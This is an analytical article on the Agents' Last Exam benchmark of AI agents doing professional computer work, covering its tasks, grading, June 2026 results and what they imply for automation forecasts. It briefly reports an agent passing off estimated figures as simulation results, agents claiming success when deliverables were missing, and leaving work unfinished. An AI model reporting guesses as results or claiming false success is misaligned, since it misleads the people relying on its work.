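# What the Agents' Last Exam results imply for forecasts of AI automating professional work

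## How Agents' Last Exam tests professional work

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, for AI agents that do professional work on a computer. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on a computer to finish a task, without a person directing each one. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley built ALE with more than 250 experts, in fields as different as radiology and accounting, and released it in June 2026 (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). At release, the best agent fully passed 24% of the public tasks.

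Agents' Last Exam began with the observation that AI systems had passed a series of famous tests in board games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, while their effect on economic output stayed small. Sun and colleagues attributed much of that gap to the tests, because AI developers improve what they can measure and nobody had a good measure of long, valuable work in fields such as finance, law or manufacturing.

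The Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute, UniPat AI and Snorkel AI supported the work with money and credits. Snorkel AI sells AI training data and evaluation, has researchers among the paper's co-authors, and publishes its own pages of ALE results. It benefits commercially if people think agents still need better tests and data. That interest matters more for its commentary than for the scores, because most of the scores come from grading code that outsiders can rerun once they have the reference answers.

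### What a forecast of automation can mean

A forecast that AI will automate professional work can be about tasks, jobs or firms, and a benchmark score is much more relevant to some of these than to others.

For an engineer in a plant that molds plastic parts, task automation means that an agent can complete a defined piece of the work, such as running a simulation of the mold and reporting the right pressures. Job automation means that an agent can replace the engineer in the whole role, including when a part drifts out of specification and the fault has to be traced through the inspection records to a fixture or a machine setting. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into actual use, which here means that the plant has bought the system, connected it to its files and changed who signs off the results. An agent could run the simulation reliably for years before any plant relied on it.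 Diffusion can also happen before job automation, because firms can adopt an agent that does a third of a job that existing staff cover poorly.

ALE measures task automation. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a company article from the week of the release, presents the benchmark as a check on forecasts that agents will outperform people at almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027, but also calls it "not a direct labor-market forecast". Sun and colleagues go further, writing that saturation, when top scores are too high for the benchmark to separate systems, would show that agents do these workflows well enough for industry to adopt them. However, the benchmark measures only task completion and does not test whether completing the tasks makes agents ready for adoption.

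### Which work the exam covers

Agents' Last Exam bases its occupation list on two US government sources. The 2018 Standard Occupational Classification lists 867 detailed occupations, and a companion database called O\*NET records what people in each occupation do and which software they use. Sun and colleagues screened all 1,016 O\*NET entries using a small language model, GPT-4o mini, with a fixed prompt. An occupation was in scope if its main outputs could be produced by a person at a computer, depended on expertise, and could be checked objectively. After the team merged variants of the same occupation, 117 remained. The team sorted these by field, method and type of product into 51 occupation groups, then added four for newer digital work that the 2018 list lacks. The resulting 55 groups fall under 13 broader domains.

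The exam draws on about 13% of the detailed occupations. That share counts job titles and doesn't directly measure the share of workers, but it gives a sense of how much the exam excludes. It deliberately leaves out physical work and desk work whose results nobody can check against a standard.

Within that scope, Agents' Last Exam covers an unusually wide range of work. Sun and colleagues used an AI-assisted classifier to map 16 earlier benchmarks onto the same 55 groups, and found 13 groups that none of them covered. SWE-bench, a well-known test built from repairs to open-source software, covered five.

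### Where the tasks come from

Experts use a web form to submit past projects that took them days or weeks. They describe each task and specify the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. Contributors whose tasks qualify become co-authors of the paper, and Snorkel AI advertises a pool of more than $100,000 for high-impact contributions.

A proposed task must match real practice, down to the software a professional would choose. It must also be a whole piece of work. Applying a color filter in the video editor DaVinci is too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is acceptable because the editor must track the animal, cut it out, composite it and match the colors. Finally, somebody must be able to verify the result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails this condition because there is no reference to compare the result with.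 Rebuilding a particular existing game in a named engine meets it because a program can compare the maps and character attributes with the original. Verifiability shapes the exam more than the other two conditions because much professional work has no single right answer, and the team either converts such work into a reproduction task or leaves it out.

The review runs through five gates:

- An advisory committee of practitioners recruits specialists across the occupation groups.
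- The specialists submit projects through the form, where AI tools help them fill gaps in the specification.
- Reviewers give verdicts like those of an academic conference, from major revision to strong accept, and send weak proposals back.
- Engineers turn accepted proposals into runnable tasks and do a dry run, returning to the expert when something is missing.
- An expert committee checks that the reference answer is correct, that the grading tolerances are neither impossibly tight nor too loose, and that the agent gets enough context to finish.

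In a June 2026 talk, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), the paper's first author, Yiyou Sun, described renaming "reject" to "major revision" to avoid discouraging contributors.

This process had produced 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances, according to the paper. A workflow is a professional procedure, and an instance is one runnable case of it with its own input and answer. For example, one workflow for programming a cutting machine has 18 instances, one per workpiece. Of the 1,490 instances, 1,167 had cleared quality control and 323 were still waiting for it. Sun and colleagues also give 960 as the number of outside submissions, with 530 commissioned tasks making up the rest of the 1,490, so it is not entirely clear what the figure of 960 refers to.

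Not every public task looks like days of work. One asks for the balance-sheet figures in a single Apple annual report. The phrase "days or weeks" describes the projects that experts were asked to upload, and the team doesn't publish measurements of how long each finished task takes a person.

### One run from start to finish

In the injection-mold task, the agent must simulate how plastic fills a four-cavity mold, packs, cools and warps. A program attached to the task lists what the task needs, then sets up a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on Google's cloud. Each agent starts with the machine in the same state, with the simulation package Moldex3D ready to use.

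The machine has four folders. The input folder holds the mold project and a file of process settings, and a second folder holds the software. The agent may write only to the output folder. The fourth folder holds the reference results, which the agent cannot access while it works.

Agents' Last Exam tests a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its action loop. The pair receives the written task description and some metadata. It then repeatedly looks at the screen or reads a command's output, chooses an action and carries it out. Because most harnesses were built around the command line, the team gave them a common set of 14 tools for mouse, keyboard and screen so that they could also operate desktop programs.

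Agents can mostly choose how to complete a task. Sun said that in some biology tasks they skipped the 3D brain viewer, worked on the underlying files with commands and still passed. A few graders do require evidence, usually a screenshot, that the agent used the intended kind of software.

A run ends when the agent decides it has finished or when the harness stops it after five hours. The grader then scores whatever is in the output folder. Only 3.8% of all runs, and 6.4% of runs on the hardest tasks, reached the time limit, so the limit accounts for little of the overall failure rate. A typical run by a leading agent took tens of minutes to a few hours and cost $3 to $10.

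### How the grader reaches a score

Each task has its own grading program, which compares the output with the reference or a rubric and returns a score from 0 to 1. The most common design, which Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score, first checks one or more preconditions, the gates. If any gate fails, the task scores 0, whatever else the agent got right. Otherwise, the grader measures quality.

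The machine-cutting workflow shows the arithmetic. Its gate is a collision check: a toolpath that would drive the cutter into the part or the fixture scores 0. For a path that clears the gate, the grader simulates the finished part, compares its surface with the reference surface at 10,000 sampled points, and computes

$$\text{score} = 0.70\,f(0.3\text{ mm}) + 0.30\,f(2.0\text{ mm}),$$

where $f(d)$ is the fraction of the surface within distance $d$ of the reference. A part with 80% of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2 mm would earn 0.86. The same part, cut by a path with one collision, would earn nothing. A machine shop would probably agree with that verdict, and the rule also stops agents from collecting credit for files that merely resemble the right answer. There can be many good toolpaths, and the grader accepts any that avoids collisions and yields the right shape. For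 numerical answers, Sun said, experts set a range within which any value gets full credit.

Sun and colleagues publish worked examples from one agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 running in the company's Claude Code harness. It scored 0.476 on the injection-mold task. Its results file passed the task's gates, which reject files that are missing, malformed or empty. The grader then compared each reported number, such as injection pressure, clamping force and cycle time, with the hidden simulation results, allowing an error of 1%. The agent had navigated Moldex3D and entered the settings, but some of the figures it reported were estimates rather than readings from a completed simulation. Roughly half credit is fair for this file, though an engineer who received it could not tell the simulated values from the guesses.

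The orchestral transcription task went worse. The agent had to turn an audio recording into a full score for 27 instruments, using the notation program Dorico, and deliver a printable PDF, a MIDI file (a machine-readable record of the notes) and a screenshot of the score in the program. It exported the MIDI file, but the PDF and the screenshot were not confirmed, so the gate failed and the score was 0. If the package had been complete, pitch and rhythm would each have counted for 30% of the score, dynamics for 20%, and instrument assignment and page layout for 10% each. The zero therefore doesn't measure how well the agent transcribed the music.

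In 93.2% of the workflows that the team has released, these graders use code alone. The other 6.8% use an AI judge, mainly for rendered scenes, photographs and video. The judge answers narrow questions written for the task, such as "Is the texture placement and orientation correct enough to pass?", and code adds up the answers to give the overall mark. Sun and colleagues distrust AI judges because the models change between releases, which could reorder the rankings unnoticed, and because a judge given a vague prompt cannot tell a nearly correct result from a correct one. Snorkel AI's article describes all the deliverables as code-graded, which is slightly too strong.

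### Pass rates, mean scores and tiers

These grades yield two summary figures. The full pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. The mean score is the average task score, including partial credit. It can't be lower than the full pass rate, because each full pass counts as one point and partial successes add to the total. For the two runs just described, the full pass rate is 0 and the mean score is 0.238. Reports of ALE results that quote one figure without saying which can therefore give very different numbers for the same agent.

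The public tasks come in three tiers:

| Tier | Tasks | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that agents of mid-2026 could partly complete |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task for each of the 55 occupation groups |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest workflows, on which most agents passed nothing |

The tier counts add up to 160, but Sun and colleagues put the public set at 150 tasks in one place and 152 in another. They compute the overall pass rate over distinct tasks, which suggests that a few tasks belong to more than one tier. Snorkel AI's archived results page, *Agents' Last Exam*, gives 147.

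The tier names, such as Near-Term and Last-Exam, describe how agents performed in 2026. The paper reports no human pass rate, so the tiers don't show how hard the tasks are for people. Tasks in different tiers sometimes differ mainly in volume. In one Full-Spectrum task, the agent must download 300 Chinese annual reports and extract details of each company's core technical staff into a spreadsheet. The same job with 1,500 reports is in Last-Exam, the hardest tier. Other Last-Exam tasks require specialist judgment throughout, such as auditing four regulatory filings on one share transfer for contradictions.

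Full-Spectrum has a different weakness, with only one task for each of its 55 groups. The later public set, v1.1, also has few tasks in some fields. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* counts two legal tasks and one in the social sciences among its 122. An overall pass rate is reasonably informative because it averages across many kinds of work, but two tasks are too few to support a claim that agents can or cannot do legal work.

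### Why most of the tasks stay private

Sun and colleagues released only about a tenth of the task instances, mainly because they worry about contamination. If tasks and answers circulate online, they can end up in the training data for new models, or developers can tune their agents to those problems, and scores then rise without a matching gain in ability. Many tasks also depend on private data or licensed software, which makes them harder to release. The team plans to replace the public set about every six months by moving private tasks into it and retiring old ones, so an agent tuned to one batch should do worse on the next.

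Even the public tasks are only partly open. Anyone can read the instructions and download the input files. Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam*, the download page from the Berkeley center behind the project, requires manual approval for access to the reference answers and forbids training on them. These rules help protect the answers, but developers can still practice on the public instructions. Sun also said that the team shares full records of agents' runs with the AI companies to help them find where their models fail.

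Sun and colleagues checked whether the small public sample resembles the rest by running Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the full pool and comparing its pass rates in each field with those on the public tasks. The correlation was 0.89, so the fields that were hard for this agent in the public set were mostly hard in the full pool too. However, the agent passed a larger share of the full pool, because the public set contains the entire Last-Exam tier while the private tasks lean toward Near-Term difficulty. The public pass rates that forecasters quote therefore come from a harder mix of work than ALE as a whole.

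## What the June 2026 results showed

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's own harness, Codex, had the highest pass rate on the public tasks in June 2026. It earned full credit on 24.0% of them (38.1% of the Near-Term tier, 22.7% of Full-Spectrum and none of Last-Exam). GPT-5.5 also came second, running in ALE-Claw, a plain harness that Sun and colleagues cut down from OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. They built it to test whether the basic parts of a harness were enough to keep up with commercial products, and found that they were. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, came third with 22.0%.

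The table shows selected results. In each tier, the first number is the full pass rate and the second is the mean score, both in percent.

| Harness and model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 11.2 | 24.0 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 22.0 |
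| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 35.8 / 65.7 | 18.2 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 10.9 | 21.1 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 / 60.8 | 20.0 / 32.7 | 2.6 / 10.7 | 20.7 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 34.3 / 61.1 | 18.2 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 8.8 | 20.4 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 29.9 / 61.2 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 2.6 / 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Droid, GPT-5.5 | 29.9 / 58.2 | 16.4 / 33.4 | 2.6 / 11.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 26.9 / 60.2 | 10.9 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 15.8 |
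| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0 / 30.4 | 7.3 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 6.6 |

Cursor and Droid are commercial coding agents that can run models from several companies, and Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

The gaps at the top are small. With about 150 distinct tasks, each task counts for two-thirds of a percentage point, so Codex's lead over Fable 5 is three tasks. When Sun and colleagues ran Codex on the same tasks three times, its mean score in each tier had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. Another run could easily change the order of the top three. The order also depends on the measure. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall mean score, at 45.8% compared with 43.0% for Codex on the June 9 leaderboard.

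The two measures together show how much credit an agent collected on the tasks it failed. With the full passes taken out, Codex's average on the remaining Near-Term tasks was

$$\frac{64.7 - 38.1}{100 - 38.1} \approx 43\%.$$

The same calculation gives 17% in Full-Spectrum and 11% in Last-Exam. These averages mix near misses with zeros from failed gates, so an average of 43% doesn't mean the typical failed deliverable was nearly half right.

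### Why the published figures disagree

Articles about the exam give at least three pass rates for the best agent of June 2026. Snorkel AI's June 9 launch article gives 26%, which some early coverage reported as 26.2%, while the leaderboard on the same page lists Codex at 25.0%. The figure to use is 24.0%, which appears in the October 2026 revision of the paper and in the Executive Brief's news item *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, published after Fable 5 had joined the leaderboard.

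Codex's drop from 25.0% to 24.0% appears to come from repeat runs. Of the June 9 top ten, only the Codex entry has a different pass rate in the revised paper. Its earlier score of 25.0% is exactly 38 of 152 tasks, which is consistent with a single run. Its revised Near-Term rate of 38.1% is about 25.5 of 67 tasks, and half a task makes sense only as an average over several runs. Codex's total running time also rose from 81 hours to 390, and its token count (the amount of text the model read and wrote) roughly tripled. The origin of the 26% is less clear, but it may be an earlier count that nobody updated when the leaderboard changed.

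Reports on the hardest tier conflict more seriously. The launch article gives 2.6% as the *average* full pass rate on Last-Exam tasks. Three weeks later, Snorkel AI's write-up of a talk by two of the paper's authors put the average below 1%, as does the revised paper. The tier has 38 tasks, so passing one task scores 2.6%. In the revised results, four of the 16 main pairings of harness and model passed one task each and the other 12 passed none, an average of about 0.7%. The launch article's 2.6% therefore matches the best result on the tier, not the average.

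Four pairings of model and harness each passed one of this tier's 38 tasks: GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid, and Opus 4.7 in Cursor. Every model that ran in its own maker's harness scored 0%, including GPT-5.5 in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code. Dawn Song, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, wrote that every frontier agent scored 0% on this tier. That is false, but the difference between one task in 38 and zero matters little for forecasts.

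Some sources also quote mean scores without labeling them. When OpenAI announced a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported a score of 53.6 on the exam, 13.1 points above Fable 5. That puts Fable 5 at 40.5, which is its mean score, so the 53.6 is also a mean. Comparing it with the 24.0% pass rate from June would wrongly suggest that the best result more than doubled within weeks. The best pass rate on the June task set did rise later, to 38.2% on Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard.

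### Results by field and by type of software

Sun and colleagues compared fields by the mean scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, averaging each model's scores across the harnesses it ran in. The two models had similar strengths, and both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, with means of roughly 55% to 85%. Business and legal tasks came next, at about 50% to 55%, and education came last, below 25%. They left out transportation because it had too few tasks.

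Sun and colleagues suggest that scores differ between fields because the models are better at some subjects than others, and because developers train them far more on tool use close to programming than on specialized professional workflows. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and differences in grading could account for part of the pattern. Financial graders commonly give credit for each correct figure in a table, so an agent that gets half the figures right gets half the marks, whereas a grader with a strict gate would give no marks for comparable work. A mean score of 50% in business and 25% in education therefore doesn't necessarily show that agents are twice as good at business. The full pass rates in these fields would also be lower than the mean scores.

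For 34% of the public tasks, the main tool is a program with a graphical interface, such as a design package or an image viewer. Agents seldom used these interfaces and instead wrote scripts and ran commands. In most pairings of harness and model, mouse, keyboard and screen actions made up a small share of all actions.

Unfamiliar graphical software can't explain most of the failures, though. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% of the 105 Linux tasks that an agent can attempt from the command line alone, almost the same as its rate on the whole public set. The same agent scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark of about 100 command-line tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks in Agents' Last Exam being harder and needing longer sessions.

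### Cost and running time

Higher spending did not reliably produce a better score. Fable 5 in Claude Code was the most expensive of the 16 main pairings, costing $2,402 for the public set, and its overall mean score was 40.5%. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 cost $326 and scored 45.8%. The cheapest of the strong entries, Composer 2.5 in Cursor, cost $87 and scored 38.5%.

Dividing these totals by the number of tasks passed gives a rough price for a fully correct piece of work:

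| Harness and model | Total cost | Tasks passed (approx.) | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | $87 | 31 | $3 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | $326 | 35 | $9 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | $2,402 | 33 | $72 |

The price per pass includes the money spent on failed attempts. It covers only what the model companies charge to use their models, so it leaves out the virtual machines, the software licenses and, above all, the time someone must spend finding out which fifth of the results are correct. An employer usually has nothing like the exam's hidden answers to check the results against.

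Running times varied just as widely. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 took a total of about 51 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 466 hours, close to three hours per task, and had a lower mean score, 37.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the variation to how each harness handles timeouts, retries and parallel work. The totals for Codex, $570 and 390 hours, are hard to compare with the rest because they may include the repeat runs.

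Agents spent only moderately more money and time on the hardest tasks. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 spent about $2.80 and 28 minutes on each Last-Exam task, compared with $2.20 and 18 minutes on each Near-Term task.

### How much the model and the harness mattered

Each score reflects both a model and a harness, so Sun and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They first tested different models in the same harness, OpenClaw. Overall pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. They then tested the same model in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, a spread of 4.9 points. Opus 4.7 ranged from 13.2% in Claude Code to 20.4% in Cursor, a spread of 7.2 points. (Another row of the table gives 13.8% for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which would narrow the spread to 6.6 points.) They concluded that the choice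 of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness, provided that the harnesses are well engineered.

The ratio of three to one depends heavily on which systems are compared. The OpenClaw results cover 14 models, from the strongest available to several cheap ones, while one harness comparison covers five products and the other three, all fairly similar. A larger and more varied group usually has a wider range. In OpenClaw, the spread among just the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) is 7.0 points, about the same as the harness effect for Opus 4.7.

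The results table also shows a much larger harness effect than the two Sun and colleagues measured. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, a difference of 13.3 points. Something evidently went badly wrong when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, and it may have been a configuration fault that OpenAI would have fixed for a paying customer. Still, the gap shows that a low score can come from the harness. On the command-line tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise ranged from 9.0% in a harness called OpenHands to 16.7% in Claude Code, although Claude Code could also use the graphical desktop on those tasks.

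The model is usually a better guide than the harness for comparing agents, but a model's score in a single harness can understate its ability by several points, and occasionally by far more.

### Why one agent failed

Sun and colleagues also used AI models to classify why Opus 4.7 failed tasks when run in Claude Code. First, OpenAI's Codex read files from each failed run and wrote a structured summary of what the agent had done right and wrong, citing a log entry for each claim. To limit the cost, Codex was told not to read the full transcript. Then GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each summary and assigned the failure to a category. Sun and colleagues report no human check of the results.

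| Category | Share of failures | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | wrong strategy 30%, stopping early or leaving out deliverables 17% |
| Understanding | 31% | gaps in domain knowledge 25%, invented data or results 6% |
| Execution | 22% | wrong output format 10%, bugs 8%, trouble with graphical interfaces 4% |

The breakdown excludes runs that failed because they ran out of time or computing resources.

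Sun and colleagues conclude from these figures that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, not the ability to execute. They add the first two categories, which together make up 78% of the failures. But they define an approach failure as one where "the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan". Only the 25% in the knowledge-gap category are failures of domain knowledge, compared with 30% for wrong strategy. The figures support the narrower conclusion that this agent failed more often through bad plans and unfinished work than through faulty execution of a sound plan.

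Even the 25% figure for knowledge gaps may be too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to recognize them by asking, "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" A competent radiologist or accountant would avoid most of the mistakes in these runs, including careless ones unrelated to specialist knowledge.

One published example shows how hard it is to tell a failure of knowledge from a failure of approach. The agent received nine chest X-rays, each with two readers' proposals for the location of a collapsed area of lung, and had to open every image in a medical viewer and choose the better proposal. It examined only a few images in detail. For the rest it relied on the coordinates of the proposed boxes and on rules of thumb, then submitted all three required files with every case filled in. It scored 0.333. The agent may have been unable to read the X-rays, or it may have been able to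 read them but skipped close examination of most of them. In another example, the agent had to reproduce a character animation about 13.6 seconds long and delivered roughly 4 seconds, with the movements toned down to keep the character's surface from distorting. That run scored 0.4285 and looks more like unfinished work than ignorance of animation.

The percentages are also for a single agent, which passed about 13% of the public tasks, while the leading agents passed over 20%. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 may have failed for different reasons.

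## The view that the results show agents are not ready for professional work

Many people who wrote about the June scores argued that AI agents cannot yet do professional work, and that forecasts of agents soon replacing professionals are therefore wrong. The scores support the first claim well, but the second also depends on how fast agents improve, which one set of scores cannot show.

Dawn Song, who led the project with Yiyou Sun, concluded that agents had become useful but were not yet job-ready. Trent (2026), in the blog post *Agentic AI Evaluation That Matches Real Work*, advised companies that buy or build agents to keep that conclusion in mind. An agent that often fails can still save its user time, because the user can throw away the bad results, but a job-ready agent would have to deliver work that nobody needs to redo.

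### The case for the view

The exam's tasks are projects that professionals had already completed, so it is hard to dismiss an agent's failure as failure on a puzzle no employer would set. Much of the earlier evidence of fast progress came from a narrower range of work. In their talk at Snorkel AI's reading group on agent research, Sun and Xinyang Han, another core author of the exam, said that existing agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for only about 7% of the US job market. They granted that much of the other 93% is physical or otherwise beyond agents. Still, forecasting the automation of law or manufacturing from coding scores requires a large extrapolation, and the drop from 82% on Terminal-Bench to about 24% on ALE suggests that the extrapolation was too optimistic.

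Sun's main example was a manufacturing workflow in which the agent must turn a 2D blueprint into a 3D model, simulate where a plastic phone shell might fail under heat, and then generate toolpaths that cut the piece without a collision. Sun said that reliably automating this sequence would transform the industry, but that no agent scored above 10% on the tasks and none fully passed. The 10% figure can't apply to every mold simulation in the exam, since Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 on one, although that run wasn't a full pass.

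Long workflows are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each of three dependent steps right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then gets all three right only

$$0.6^3 \approx 22\%$$

of the time. This agent might impress someone who tried it on single steps, and it would still fail most of the projects built from them.

Trent adds that agents often report success when files are missing or counts are wrong, and calls this the most common failure in evaluations of professional work. That would be a serious obstacle to using agents unsupervised, because an employer would have to check everything. The exam's own failure analysis doesn't confirm that this failure is the most common. It covered one agent, found that wrong strategy was the largest cause of failure, and had no category for false reports of success.

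In an interview for The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026), Sun said that agents "still lack practical experience when it comes to execution-heavy workflows". They have trouble choosing how to approach a task and changing methods when the first one fails. This fits the failure analysis, which attributed a large share of failures to wrong strategies.

The College Fix also quoted the Berkeley team's judgment that agents are "still far from human-level performance" on the hardest tasks. Without a human pass rate for comparison, "human-level" can only mean that an expert once completed each project, which doesn't show that a typical professional would satisfy the same grader in one five-hour session.

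### The forecasts the exam was meant to test

Sun told the website FrontierNews.ai that the team built the exam to test widespread predictions that agents would "surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027". PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and business technology, brought the quotation to a wider audience in *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun attributed a similar forecast to "Anthropic's chief" (chief executive Dario Amodei), that AI will surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. This is nearly word for word the headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* (2025), but the headline uses "could" instead of "will".

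The headline came from an interview Amodei gave to the Wall Street Journal at Davos in January 2025. He was less certain than either version suggests. In the passage Windows Central quoted, he said "I don't know if it'll be 2027" and thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer".

Later that month, Amodei gave a firmer date in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay arguing for restricting chip exports to China. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. This is the closest match to the dates in Sun's version, but it is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and Amodei didn't discuss employment in the essay.

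A year later, Amodei gave separate dates for capability and jobs. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI might be "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years", and that it would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. He also said it was uncertain whether exponential progress would continue. Fortune (2026) reported a stronger prediction from Davos that month: AI would take over software engineers' work within a year, and half of all white-collar jobs would be gone within five, which would still leave the other half in 2031. Fortune was paraphrasing, so the essay is better evidence of what Amodei believed.

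Microsoft's AI chief, like Amodei, had made predictions about office work. In early June, days before the exam's release, Auraboros' daily news digest, *The Agentic Intelligence Report* (2026), listed a headline from The Verge that the Microsoft executive had walked back comments about AI taking over white-collar work.

None of Amodei's forecasts is quite the one that Sun described. Sun's version keeps the dates and the sweep of the January 2025 essay but replaces "things" with "jobs". The forecast changed further as others repeated it:

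| Who stated it | What agents or AI would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 essay | Be smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Sun, to FrontierNews.ai | Surpass humans in almost all jobs | 2026–2027 |
| PYMNTS, article text | Replace workers across most knowledge jobs | Within one to two years |
| PYMNTS, online summary | Take over jobs | By July 2026 |

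The last version is the easiest to refute. But when PYMNTS reported on July 24 that the promise "didn't hold up", a forecast for 2026–2027 still had about 17 months left to run.

The exam is a better test of Amodei's original forecast, which was about capability, than of the versions about jobs, which also depend on how quickly employers adopt AI. An AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things should be able to finish most of the computer projects that human professionals have finished. If the best agents still fail most of these projects at the end of 2027, the original forecast will have been wrong, whatever has happened to employment.

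### What the press and vendors concluded

Some of the early coverage was about how the models compared rather than about jobs. VentureBeat's *Surprise upset*, published on June 10, presented the results as a GPT-5.5 win over Claude Fable 5. The lead was only about three tasks, which is weak evidence of an upset, and the models' ranking is little help in predicting when either could replace a professional.

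Vendors were quicker to draw lessons for business. Snorkel AI's launch article described the results as "a reality check" on the forecasts for 2026 and 2027. In a June 12 blog post, Noqta, a technology vendor, contrasted the best score with the claim that agents would be "job-ready by 2027" and told businesses that the results should reshape their plans for agents. Both companies reported real scores, but companies that sell AI evaluation or advice gain when customers decide they need more of it.

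PYMNTS gave the most specific advice, telling companies to use agents for narrow, well-defined tasks and keep people on open-ended projects that require judgment. This may well be good advice, but the exam provides little evidence for it. Every task in ALE has a specified deliverable and a checkable answer, so there are no open-ended tasks to compare with. Agents were also unreliable on the easier work. The best pass rate PYMNTS quoted for the easier tier was 42.4%, from an early version of the results, and few employers would leave an agent unsupervised at that rate.

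PYMNTS's own surveys are more relevant to what companies were doing. About 7% of US finance chiefs were using agents in day-to-day finance operations, and another 5% were testing them. These deployments were mostly for structured, repeatable tasks with clear rules. By contrast, more than eight in ten finance chiefs at large companies were using or seriously considering some kind of AI for accounts payable. The surveys fit Song's distinction between useful and job-ready, but caution, cost and integration could also explain why so few had deployed agents.

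The PYMNTS headline was also slightly out of date. Nine days earlier, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the center behind the exam, had reported that the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully passed 30.6% of the June tasks, a failure rate of about seven in ten.

Neither PYMNTS nor The College Fix quoted an economist on what the scores imply for employment. The College Fix's outside comment came from Peyton Hornberger, a spokesperson for the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. Hornberger accepted that AI may not be able to replace humans completely yet, but said the technology was "trending towards a fully automated workforce". Hornberger also wanted independent testing of AI systems, because without a standard benchmark it is hard to judge the results companies report about their own models.

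The view persisted after scores first rose. In September, Trent described GPT-5.6 Sol's 52.7% on one index of ALE results as "real progress" but still not job-ready performance. The 24% pass rate from June did not come from that index, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### From the June scores to a forecast

Written out in steps, the argument against near-term replacement runs as follows:

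1. The exam's tasks are real professional work.
2. The best agents of June 2026 failed about three-quarters of them.
3. So those agents could not do most professional computer work on their own.
4. So forecasts that agents will surpass or replace professionals by the end of 2027 are wrong.

The first three steps make a reasonable case that agents were not ready for professional work in June 2026. The exam covers only work with checkable results, and its public tasks are harder on average than the full pool, so "most" in step 3 is somewhat uncertain. But agents that could take over professional work should have passed far more of these tasks. The results were therefore evidence against claims at the time that agents were ready to replace accountants or engineers.

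Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because agents could improve a great deal before the end of 2027. The argument also needs the premise that they will improve too slowly. If matching professionals at this kind of work meant passing 90% of the June tasks, the best pass rate would have to rise by 66 percentage points in about 18 months, or between three and four points a month. Judging whether that is realistic requires data on trends, and the June results cover only one point in time.

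The scores still matter to the forecast. Amodei's window of 2026–2027 included the first half of 2026, and the exam showed that agents hadn't reached the predicted level by then. Somebody who began with that forecast should have shifted some of their expectation toward late 2027 and beyond. The shift should have been large if they thought agents on course for 2027 would already be passing 70% of such tasks in June, since the score was 24%, and small if they expected a low score followed by a steep climb. The forecasts quoted above included no mid-2026 figure for any test of this kind, so nobody can say whether agents were behind schedule, or by exactly how much.

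Sun didn't take step 4 either. Sun told The College Fix that it was "still too early for us to draw conclusions about the rate of progress". Sun expected many of the current limitations to "improve substantially over time" as developers worked on them.

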